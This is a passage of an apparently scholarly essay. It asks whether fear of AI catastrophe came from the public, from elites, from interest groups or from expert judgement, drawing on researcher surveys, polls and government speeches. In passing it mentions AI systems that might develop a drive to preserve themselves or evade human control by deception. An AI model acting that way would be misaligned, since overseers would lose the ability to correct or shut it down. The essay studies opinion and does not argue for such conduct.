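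In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google and began to warn publicly about the technology. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks. The one-sentence statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

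Signing this statement is better evidence of concern about extinction than signing the pause letter, because the sentence contains little else to agree with. It doesn't show that the signatory thinks extinction is likely, since someone who put the chance at 1 per cent could reasonably sign.

| Year | Who gave the warning | Position | AI company, public office or large funding at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
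| 1951 | Alan Turing | Reader at the University of Manchester | None |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener | Professor at MIT | None |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | Statistician at Oxford | None |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | Academic and novelist | None |
| 2001 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Researcher at his own institute | Small private donations |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | Professor at Oxford | No company or office; donors supported his institute |
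| March 2023 | Organisers of the pause letter | Non-profit organisation | Large donations; some signatories had AI companies |
| May 2023 | Organisers of the extinction statement | Non-profit organisation | Philanthropic grants; signatories ran three leading AI companies |

### Why none of the three models fits neatly

The grassroots model has the least support in this record. The early authors addressed colleagues and students, and nothing suggests that they were passing on a public fear. Pueyo criticises later moves to exclude the public. However, stories of rebellious machines had been popular since at least Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and nobody measured how seriously audiences took them.

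The strict elite-engineered model does not fit the early authors either. Turing, Wiener and Good had no industry to protect, and their warnings reflected badly on a technology they had helped to create. Company heads signed the extinction statement 72 years after Turing's lecture, so whatever their motives, they cannot have invented the fear, although they may have helped to spread it.

The interest-group model fits better from 2000 onwards, when there were organisations with donors and staff, and their income depended on people taking the problem seriously. The model can explain how a fear that had stayed in lectures and journals for decades acquired full-time advocates, but not where the argument came from, because the central ideas were already at least 35 years old. Yudkowsky's first donors had paid him to build AI, so he risked losing their support when he decided it was dangerous. This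 suggests that he was sincere, as campaigners in this model usually are.

Specialist judgement, the fourth hypothesis in the worked example above, explains the early warnings better, since Turing and Wiener published theirs long before anyone offered money for them. The hypothesis is less able to explain the years from 1993 to 2014, when the most prominent voices were a novelist, a self-taught writer and a philosopher.

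### Were the early warners an epistemic community?

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. They gain influence because governments turn to them when unsure how to handle a technical problem. In Haas's best-known case, marine scientists and ecologists persuaded Mediterranean governments to act together against pollution, partly by taking posts inside those governments.

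Haas also wrote that an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes.

The circle around Yudkowsky and Bostrom meets part of this definition. Its members shared a concern for humanity's long-term survival and a detailed account of how a machine could threaten it, but they had less of a policy aim. As Pueyo complains, they treated the danger as a technical problem, to be solved by giving machines the right goals, and left the economic and political system alone.

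Yudkowsky and Bostrom clearly lacked recognised expertise in AI. Yudkowsky had no degree, and Bostrom's standing was in philosophy. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people were concerned, while others ignored the matter or considered it science fiction. Turing, Wiener and Good had ample standing, but they wrote years apart and never formed a network with a common policy.

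Well-known AI researchers also rejected the argument outright. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects their objections to rebut them. Andrew Ng thought the distant future too uncertain to be worth planning for. Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, thought people were mistaking progress in one part of AI for progress towards a machine with a will of its own. Michael Littman said in 2015 that designing safety measures for such a machine was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

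Academics also had a professional reason to keep quiet. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces their dislike of speculation to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. A junior researcher who talked about superintelligence in 2005 could expect to look foolish. We should therefore expect outsiders to speak first even if many insiders had private doubts, so the insiders' silence is weak evidence about what they believed.

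The Future of Life Institute defended its proposed pause by pointing to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Scientists halted some of those experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The biologists who called for that halt were leaders in the research they wanted to stop, whereas the organisers of the pause letter were not training large AI models. The companies that were training them did not stop.

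By mid-2023, Haas's definition of an epistemic community fitted the people warning about AI better. Hinton and Bengio were among the most recognised experts in the field, and the group shared a policy aim, though a vague one. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that an "AI safety epistemic community" existed, held together by online forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. They use the term more loosely than Haas, for a group that produces knowledge in its own way, whether or not other specialists accept its authority. The early circle does not meet Haas's definition, because it was a group of outsiders with a shared theory, and recognised specialists joined only later.

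### What AI researchers answer in surveys

Two prominent converts do not show what the rest of the field believed. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, but two of the groups had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, and so were unusually interested in the subject.

The research group AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 survey, and Alexander gives figures from the 2024 survey. A team at University College London (UCL) took a different approach, described in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find the causes of the disagreement.

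| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading conferences and journals | Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers to this version) |
| AI Impacts, 2024, as Alexander reports | 1,580 researchers who had presented at major conferences | Probability of the same outcome | Over half gave at least 10% |
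| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, of whom 3,718 answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% existential risk; 4.0% alignment and control |
| Field, 2025 | 111 of 1,090 people emailed, mostly academics | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

The results from 2024 seem to conflict mainly because the questions measure different things. Over half of one group of researchers gave extinction or something similar at least a 10 per cent chance, while about 3 per cent of another group named existential risk as their main worry. The groups differ somewhat too, since the UCL team also wrote to social scientists and to people who apply AI in other fields.

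A researcher might give extinction a 10 per cent chance and be certain that AI will spread misinformation. This researcher would join the majority in the AI Impacts survey when asked for a probability, but may well answer "misinformation" when asked for a single greatest worry. If half of all researchers thought like this, both results could be true. The first question measures what people believe about a risk when someone raises it, while the second measures the risk's salience, meaning how high it ranks among their concerns.

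Survey researchers have known about this effect for decades. In 1987 Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported an experiment that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. About 2 per cent mentioned one of four rarely cited problems, such as the quality of public schools, when they answered in their own words. When the interviewer read out those four problems and allowed people to name something else, 60 per cent chose one of the four.

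The 3 per cent is also a narrow count. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the UCL answers, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Adding together the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment gives a total of at most 12 per cent, since one answer could fall into several categories. Malicious use alone came to 10.6 per cent. Even on the broader count, few researchers put loss of control first, and 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

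Critics have objected to the prompted questions in particular. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says he declined to take part in 2023 because many questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared extinction. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because nobody had specified how extinction would come about. Others pointed out that donors linked to effective altruism had helped fund AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that at least one survey should ask researchers directly about extinction.

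AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the criticism that worried people were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 15 per cent of those who received it took part. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. The UCL team had a lower response rate, 7.6 per cent counting everyone who started and about 4 per cent counting only the responses they analysed. Self-selection can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent on a similar question among people who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard, three times the mean for researchers in 2023.

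The wording of the prompted question matters too. AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than AI advances causing that outcome in any way. Yet the median for this version was 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for the general one. Different people answered the two versions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Respondents probably gave the higher figure because a concrete mechanism made the danger easier to imagine. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

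Field's results contain a similar tension. Although 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Field finds two clusters of belief, one that AI is a tool people can always switch off and the other that it is an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Respondents in the first cluster knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better explanation might change the sceptics' minds, but it is just as possible that people read about AI safety because they are already worried. The sample is not enough to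 tell which is right, and most of the safety researchers in it came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

Opinion may have moved since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The interviews about the pause letter showed that such a preference need not come from fear of extinction.

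None of these surveys can show that researchers reached their view independently of the people who had been warning them. AI Impacts ran its first in 2016, two years after *Superintelligence* came out. In 2023 it looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not inflate the figure, but it also suggests that many researchers were guessing about an unfamiliar question rather than reporting a conclusion from their work.

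## Public sentiment as the source

If the grassroots model explains fear of AI catastrophe, many people must have been afraid before campaigners and newspapers took up the subject. There are a few early polls on AI, almost all of them American, but none on the Mods and Rockers.

### Opinion before 2023

In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do society more good or more harm, and 39 per cent expected more harm while 20 per cent expected more good. When Monmouth University repeated the question in spring 2015, 42 per cent expected more harm and 11 per cent more good. Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also reports that 72 per cent expected machines that could think for themselves to hurt jobs and the economy. General concern about AI was therefore common long before OpenAI released ChatGPT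 in November 2022.

Monmouth's 2015 telephone poll of 1,005 adults also asked about extinction. Eight years before the pause letter, 44 per cent were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Some warnings had already reached the press, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before and Elon Musk had called AI our biggest existential threat. But 30 per cent of respondents had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", and only 12 per cent had heard a lot about recent developments in it. Those who had heard a lot were about as worried as those who had heard nothing, whereas one would expect them to be more worried if the warnings had caused the worry.

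The worry may have come from films or from an older distrust of clever machines. Some of it may have come from the interview itself, because people will give an opinion on a danger they had never considered until an interviewer described it over the phone. The interviewers explained AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which brings a rebellious robot to mind more easily than a spam filter. So in 2015 many Americans were ready to say they were worried, which is the least the grassroots model needs. The poll did not measure whether they talked about the worry among themselves or acted on it.

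Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to trace opinion further back through *The New York Times*. They collected the more than three million articles the newspaper had published since 1986 and paid workers to rate some 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. However, the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI grew to more than three times its 1980s level. This measure is rough, because the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on fear of military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express that fear.

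A newspaper is also a doubtful guide to public opinion. While the *Times* was printing two or three optimistic articles for every pessimistic one, Monmouth's respondents who expected more harm than good outnumbered those who expected the reverse by nearly four to one. The two measures are not equivalent, since a report of a technical breakthrough could count as optimistic, but the public evidently did not take its view from the newspaper's tone.

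The growing fear of losing control in the newspaper's coverage does not seem to have come from its readers either. The examples Fast and Horvitz quote are reports about specialists and celebrities: computer scientists debating limits on research in 2009, and Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in 2015. Coverage of AI began to rise in late 2009, after a front-page story on the scientists' meeting, which was part of an inquiry Horvitz had co-chaired. Fast and Horvitz found the same rise in fear of losing control among users of the discussion site Reddit between 2010 and 2015. But people who post about AI on Reddit are hardly typical of the public, and they read the news, so their fear may have come from it.

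In late January 2023, some seven weeks before the pause letter, Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) repeated its 2015 questions. The share of respondents worried about AI's threat to human existence had risen from 44 to 55 per cent, and the share who were very worried from 16 to 25 per cent. Answers about harm and good, jobs and quality of life had hardly changed. Fear of catastrophe therefore rose before either of the 2023 open letters, without a similar rise in general concern. The two polls do not show when the rise occurred between 2015 and 2023. It could have come as late as the two months after the release of ChatGPT, which 60 per cent of respondents had heard of. As in 2015, people who had heard a lot about AI were no more worried about extinction than other respondents.

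### The jump in 2023

General concern rose later, and abruptly. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned went from 37 per cent in 2021 to 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that last figure since.

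Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT became famous, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, Hinton left Google, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which suggests a cause that reached the whole country at about the same time rather than a strain building up in one part of it. Because these events came within months of one another, an annual survey cannot show which of them was the cause.

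In Monmouth's January poll, most Americans had heard of ChatGPT, yet they judged AI's harms and benefits much as people had in 2015. News of the chatbot alone had probably not changed their minds, so the cause may lie later in the year, in the warnings, wider use of chatbots or the amount of coverage. I would put little weight on this inference, because the two organisations' questions differ a good deal.

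The warnings that drew most attention that spring were about extinction and loss of control, while Pew asked about daily life. If the warnings caused the jump, they did so by making people uneasy about AI in general. Some evidence counts against personal experience as the cause. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) found Americans much warier of AI in 2023 than in 2021, although they reported no more knowledge of it or daily contact with it.

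The most useful series on fear of catastrophe comes from the pollster YouGov and begins twelve days after the pause letter. On 3 April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Two earlier questions, on machines overtaking human intelligence and on the proposed pause, might have suggested the idea to respondents, so YouGov ran a second poll within days. It moved the pause question later, dropped the one about machine intelligence, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI as one of nine possible causes. The result was again 46 per cent.

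The share then fell to 43 per cent in YouGov's poll that November, 39 per cent in a 2024 poll and 36 per cent in YouGov's December 2024 poll. It was 37 per cent in March 2025, then rose to 43 per cent that June (YouGov, 2025) and 45 per cent in the spring of 2026 (YouGov, 2026). The table shows these figures alongside Pew's and workers' answers to YouGov's question about losing their job, hours or pay to AI.

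| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov: workers concerned about their own job, hours or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 35% (July) |
| 2024 | 51% | 39%, then 36% (December) | 35% (March), 34% (August) |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 35% (June) |
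| 2026 | 52% | 45% (March–April) | 36% (March–April) |

Most of YouGov's samples had 1,000 to 2,000 people, so a change of two or three points may be chance. The fall of ten points by the end of 2024 and most of the recovery are too large for that. Pew's figure hardly moved over the same period, which suggests that fear of extinction and general concern do not depend on the same things. But Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026, a dip much like that in fear of extinction. General concern may therefore be less steady than Pew's question makes it look.

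Because YouGov's polling on this began only after the pause letter, its first reading could be a peak caused by the letter or the usual level of fear. The recovery to 45 per cent three years later makes a brief scare less likely, though new events could have revived the fear.

Pew's flat total also combines two opposite shifts that cancel out. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026 among adults under 30, but fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup finds the same shift among people under 30, 47 per cent of whom now expect more harm than good, up from 30 per cent in 2023.

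### Worry and salience

People can tell a pollster that AI may end the human race and then give it little further thought. When the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

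The figure in Jain's title is the share of voters who expected extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and did rank it as one. Roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, against one in eighteen of everyone else. Because the percentages are rounded, the true gap could be somewhat wider or close to zero. It also follows that about two-thirds of the voters who made AI a top issue did not think extinction likely, and were presumably thinking of jobs or something else.

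Open-ended questions produce similar results. In mid-June 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) published a survey that asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in their own words. The economy came first with 34 per cent. Climate had its own category, at 1 per cent, but AI did not. The "economy" category may include answers about losing jobs to AI, but answers about AI causing extinction would probably fall under "other", which totalled 6 per cent.

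AI was a minor worry for most Americans even in April 2023, weeks after the pause letter. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked 2,444 Americans how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72 per cent of adults worried little or not at all. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI. The organisation is sympathetic to concern about AI risk, so it had no obvious reason to understate these worries.

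Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. In the same survey, 9 per cent thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty. A YouGov poll that month set no time limit, and 44 per cent called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. Some of them may have been thinking of a danger centuries away.

YouGov's poll on nine possible causes of human extinction shows how readily people say they are worried about a threat once a pollster names it. AI came fifth, with 46 per cent of Americans at least somewhat concerned, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 per cent each), a pandemic (53) and climate change (52). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. Before reading the list, 43 per cent had said they were concerned about human extinction from any cause, fewer than were then concerned about AI alone. Naming a cause raised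 the figure, much as it did when AI Impacts asked AI researchers about a specific mechanism.

Low salience does not show that people are insincere. Voters who expect extinction may think neither they nor any candidate can do anything about it, and so vote on food prices instead. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but the political damage to Republicans became visible only after the Supreme Court overturned it.

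Low salience, though, is a serious problem for the grassroots model. In these polls, many people were willing to agree that AI might end the world, but very few were asking for action on it before other issues.

### Is fear of catastrophe displaced fear about jobs?

Defenders of the grassroots model could still argue that fear of extinction is displaced anxiety about something else, most obviously job insecurity. If so, people with less secure jobs and lower incomes should fear catastrophe more, and that fear should rise and fall with worry about work.

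One objection to the displacement explanation is that displacement is supposed to happen when the real source of anxiety is hard to name. Americans openly say they expect AI to reduce jobs, so they have little need to disguise that worry as a fear of extinction. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Gallup puts the share who expect fewer jobs within ten years at 79 per cent. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 per cent in less than a year.

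The closest thing to a direct test is *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible harms from AI on a scale from 0 to 4. Twelve characteristics, including income, social class, education, age and politics, together explained 8 per cent of the variance in people's average ratings. Even twelve irrelevant characteristics would typically appear to explain about 3 per cent in a sample of this size. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a detectable difference, and both effects were small.

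That result concerns average worry about all 16 harms. For superintelligence alone, spirituality was again the only characteristic with more than a negligible correlation. Neither income nor class stood out, although one would expect them to if displacement were at work. However, they are imperfect measures of job insecurity, since a well-paid programmer may feel less secure than a badly paid nurse.

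Travis M. also found that people who worried more about one of the 16 concerns tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. Worry about jobs therefore went with worry about superintelligence. This doesn't show that people displace anxiety about work onto superintelligence, because worry about plagiarism and worry about romantic attachments to chatbots went together in the same way. A general disposition to worry about AI, or a habit of choosing high ratings, would explain the pattern. Participants also ranked job losses fourth and superintelligence thirteenth, so any anxiety they had about work had not shifted to the more distant danger.

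In YouGov's 2026 poll, 49 per cent of people in households with less than $50,000 a year were concerned about the end of the human race, against 43 per cent in households with more than $100,000. A gap that small could be chance in samples of this size. Age is more informative, because most people over 65 have left work and cannot lose a job to AI. Yet 44 per cent of people over 65 were concerned about extinction, against 43 per cent of adults under 30. The older group may still worry about their grandchildren's jobs.

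Changes over time do not fit displacement either. As the table shows, the share of workers concerned about their own job, hours or pay stayed between 34 and 36 per cent from 2023 to 2026, while fear of extinction fell by ten points and then recovered. According to YouGov, the share of workers who thought AI would cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025, though fear of extinction was rising for part of that time.

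Concern among frequent users of AI is harder to explain. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Frequent users may have jobs that AI is more likely to change, which would fit the displacement theory. They may also have read more of the warnings, or have been more impressed by what the tools could do. Many of them were probably young, and adults under 30 in that poll were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned.

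The pattern is too unstable to support any of these explanations. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, the heaviest users of technology were the least worried about extinction, at 36 per cent, and people who did not rely on technology at all were the most worried, at 56 per cent. College graduates were about half as likely to worry as people with no education beyond high school. Monmouth found older people more worried in January 2023, YouGov found younger people more worried three months later, and by 2026 the age difference had disappeared. Monmouth telephoned a random sample while YouGov used an online panel of volunteers, which may explain some of the reversal.

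Fear of extinction from AI may have more to do with general gloom about the human future than with worries about work. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18 per cent of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause. Among adults under 30, 62 per cent were concerned about extinction in general and 60 per cent about extinction by AI. For people over 65, the figures were 29 and 30 per cent. No poll could count against the theory that these fears are displaced from some deeper unease.

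Fear for jobs fits the grassroots model much better. Nearly three-quarters of Monmouth's respondents shared it in 2015, and the first *New York Times* article that Fast and Horvitz found on the subject dates from the early 1980s. But the fear does not come mainly from experience. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 2 per cent said they had lost a job, hours or pay to AI, and 74 per cent knew nobody who had. Far more people expect AI to destroy jobs than expect it to take theirs. Most people who expect job losses must have got the idea from the news, employers or their own reasoning about what AI can do.

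### Opposition to data centres

The clearest case of local concern is opposition to data centres, which house the computers that run AI, take up land and use a great deal of electricity. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in February and March 2026, while 21 per cent supported them. It describes communities worried about energy costs and local effects. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61 per cent and support had fallen to 14 per cent.

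Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 1,241 people took part in both surveys, so a different sample cannot explain the rise in opposition. Strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 per cent. Opposition rose more among Republicans than among Democrats, from 39 to 54 per cent, although Democrats remained more opposed, at 69 per cent. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 40 per cent, a change well within the margin of error.

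People can evidently oppose data centres without opposing AI. In the summer survey, 54 per cent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Opposition to data centres was similar in the two groups, at 64 and 60 per cent respectively. Heavy users may still object to higher electricity bills. In the spring survey, 38 per cent of respondents expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs, while 14 per cent expected a good one.

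This matches the grassroots model's prediction about what people fear. Neighbours can see a data centre and speak against it at a planning meeting without any theory of machine intelligence. But the polls don't show who called the meetings. Local protest also needs organisers, who may get help from environmental groups or politicians with interests of their own. And news of disputes elsewhere probably contributed to the 12-point rise in the national sample, since most people in it are unlikely to have a data centre planned nearby. Local feeling and organised agitation are likely to be mixed, as Goode and Ben-Yehuda would expect.

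It is unclear whether this opposition increases fear of catastrophe. It might, if people who come to a meeting about water and noise also hear about superintelligence there, or if they come to distrust AI companies and then believe the worst of their products. The Annenberg figures show no sign of this so far. If the protests were making people more pessimistic about AI, expectations of its effect on the country should have worsened, and they did not. But four months may be too short for a change to appear, and the centre did not ask about extinction.

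The two concerns might instead compete. Local newspapers have limited space, and a councillor who has spent the evening on electricity prices may have no patience left for discussing existential risk. Such competition would affect salience more than worry, since people can easily worry about both. The positive correlations that Travis M. found suggest that one worry about AI does not usually displace another, although data centres were not among the 16 harms in that study.

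People can also form an alliance without sharing a fear. In July 2026 YouGov (2026) found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a view that someone who fears extinction, a worried translator and the neighbour of a building site could all hold. A similar mixture of people signed the pause letter. Neighbours who oppose a data centre and people who fear a superintelligence can both ask a county to refuse permission. If the company then builds two counties away, the refusal has satisfied the neighbours but has not helped those who fear extinction.

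## Governments as the source

Many Americans tell pollsters that AI might end the human race, but few ask politicians to do anything about it. In the elite-engineered model, officials frighten the public instead of responding to its fears. If governments were the source of the fear of AI catastrophe in this sense, officials must have promoted it before it was widespread, privately doubted the danger and expected the fear to divert attention from another problem. Some scholars think fear of mugging diverted attention in this way in Britain in the 1970s.

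With AI, the neglected problem could be the harm the technology already does. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes this accusation for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. He thinks AI executives talked about the end of civilisation in 2023 to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and the AI Act, which the European Union was then negotiating. In his account, politicians only took up the idea, which is a weaker charge than engineering a panic.

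### Official documents before 2023

To support his account, Kayser-Bril writes that official documents, such as American ones from 2016 and European ones from 2021, "never mention societal collapse" among the risks of AI.

In the White House's main report on AI, from October 2016, officials wrote that superintelligent machines might escape human control, with people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The warning comes from a passage on general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person at every kind of thinking. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, reproduces the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

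They raised the idea to set it aside. They traced it to science fiction and to recent remarks by some influential industry leaders, and expected general AI to be at least decades away. They concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", and argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Kayser-Bril is therefore roughly right about their priorities, though wrong about what they wrote.

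These officials could have raised the alarm but did not. When the White House asked for comments that year, Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed research on keeping advanced AI under control. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, advised officials not to use alarming terms for a risk nobody could quantify. President Obama expressed a similar view in an interview with the magazine *Wired*, quoted by Robohub. He said most people were not worrying about the "singularity", the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence, but about losing their jobs to a machine. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected officials of deliberately understating what AI would do to avoid alarming the public. If he was right, they did the opposite of what the elite-engineered model requires.

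Kayser-Bril's claim better fits the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the 2021 draft of the AI Act. In its opening pages, the Commission discusses safety, fundamental rights, bias and systems too opaque to check. It proposed to intervene only where there was already cause for concern or where one could reasonably expect it "in the near future", which largely excludes a hypothetical superintelligence.

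Britain was a partial exception. The government said in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took seriously the long-term risk of a general AI whose goals did not match human ones. This was 18 months before the pause letter but seven years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and one sentence in a strategy mostly about economic growth did not amount to a campaign.

### The speeches of 2023

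Political leaders began to talk publicly about catastrophe in the months after the pause letter. On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In June António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, said that the alarm bells about AI were loudest from the developers who had designed it.

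In her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. She presented it as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". Like Guterres, she was openly passing on other people's fear.

In the same speech, von der Leyen urged the European Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, which would be an odd thing to do if she meant to divert attention from present harms. Kayser-Bril points out that she also praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted, and he writes that she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later. But the Act became law in 2024. The Commission formally proposed delaying some of its main obligations in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and defended the proposal as a way to cut costs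 for business.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review academic writing on existential risk from AI and argue that the idea is already shaping policy. Besides von der Leyen's speech, they cite Yoshua Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair a group working on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a Californian AI safety bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft and the state's governor vetoed. In each case officials took a text, a person or a proposal from outside government.

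Britain's government came closest to leading concern about AI risk. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Sunak held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In a speech the week before, Sunak had said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. But he also said that people did not need to lose sleep over this and that he did not want to be alarmist, which suggests he was not trying to start a panic.

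Sunak stood to gain from the summit. He wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation, and his party was far behind in the polls. He also promised not to "rush to regulate", which suited the companies. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit concentrated on remote dangers and left out the people AI was already affecting. The charge of diversion is somewhat persuasive here, since a government can look active by addressing a distant danger while it neglects a present one. But Sunak's government had already chosen light regulation in a white paper in March 2023, before he began to warn about AI, so it did not need the fear to justify that policy.

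President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required the developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and share the results with the government. The order covered models that might evade human control by deception, but its opening listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation and harm to workers. The summit focused on catastrophic risks, but in London on its first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris argued that present harms could also be existential for the people affected, such as an elderly person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

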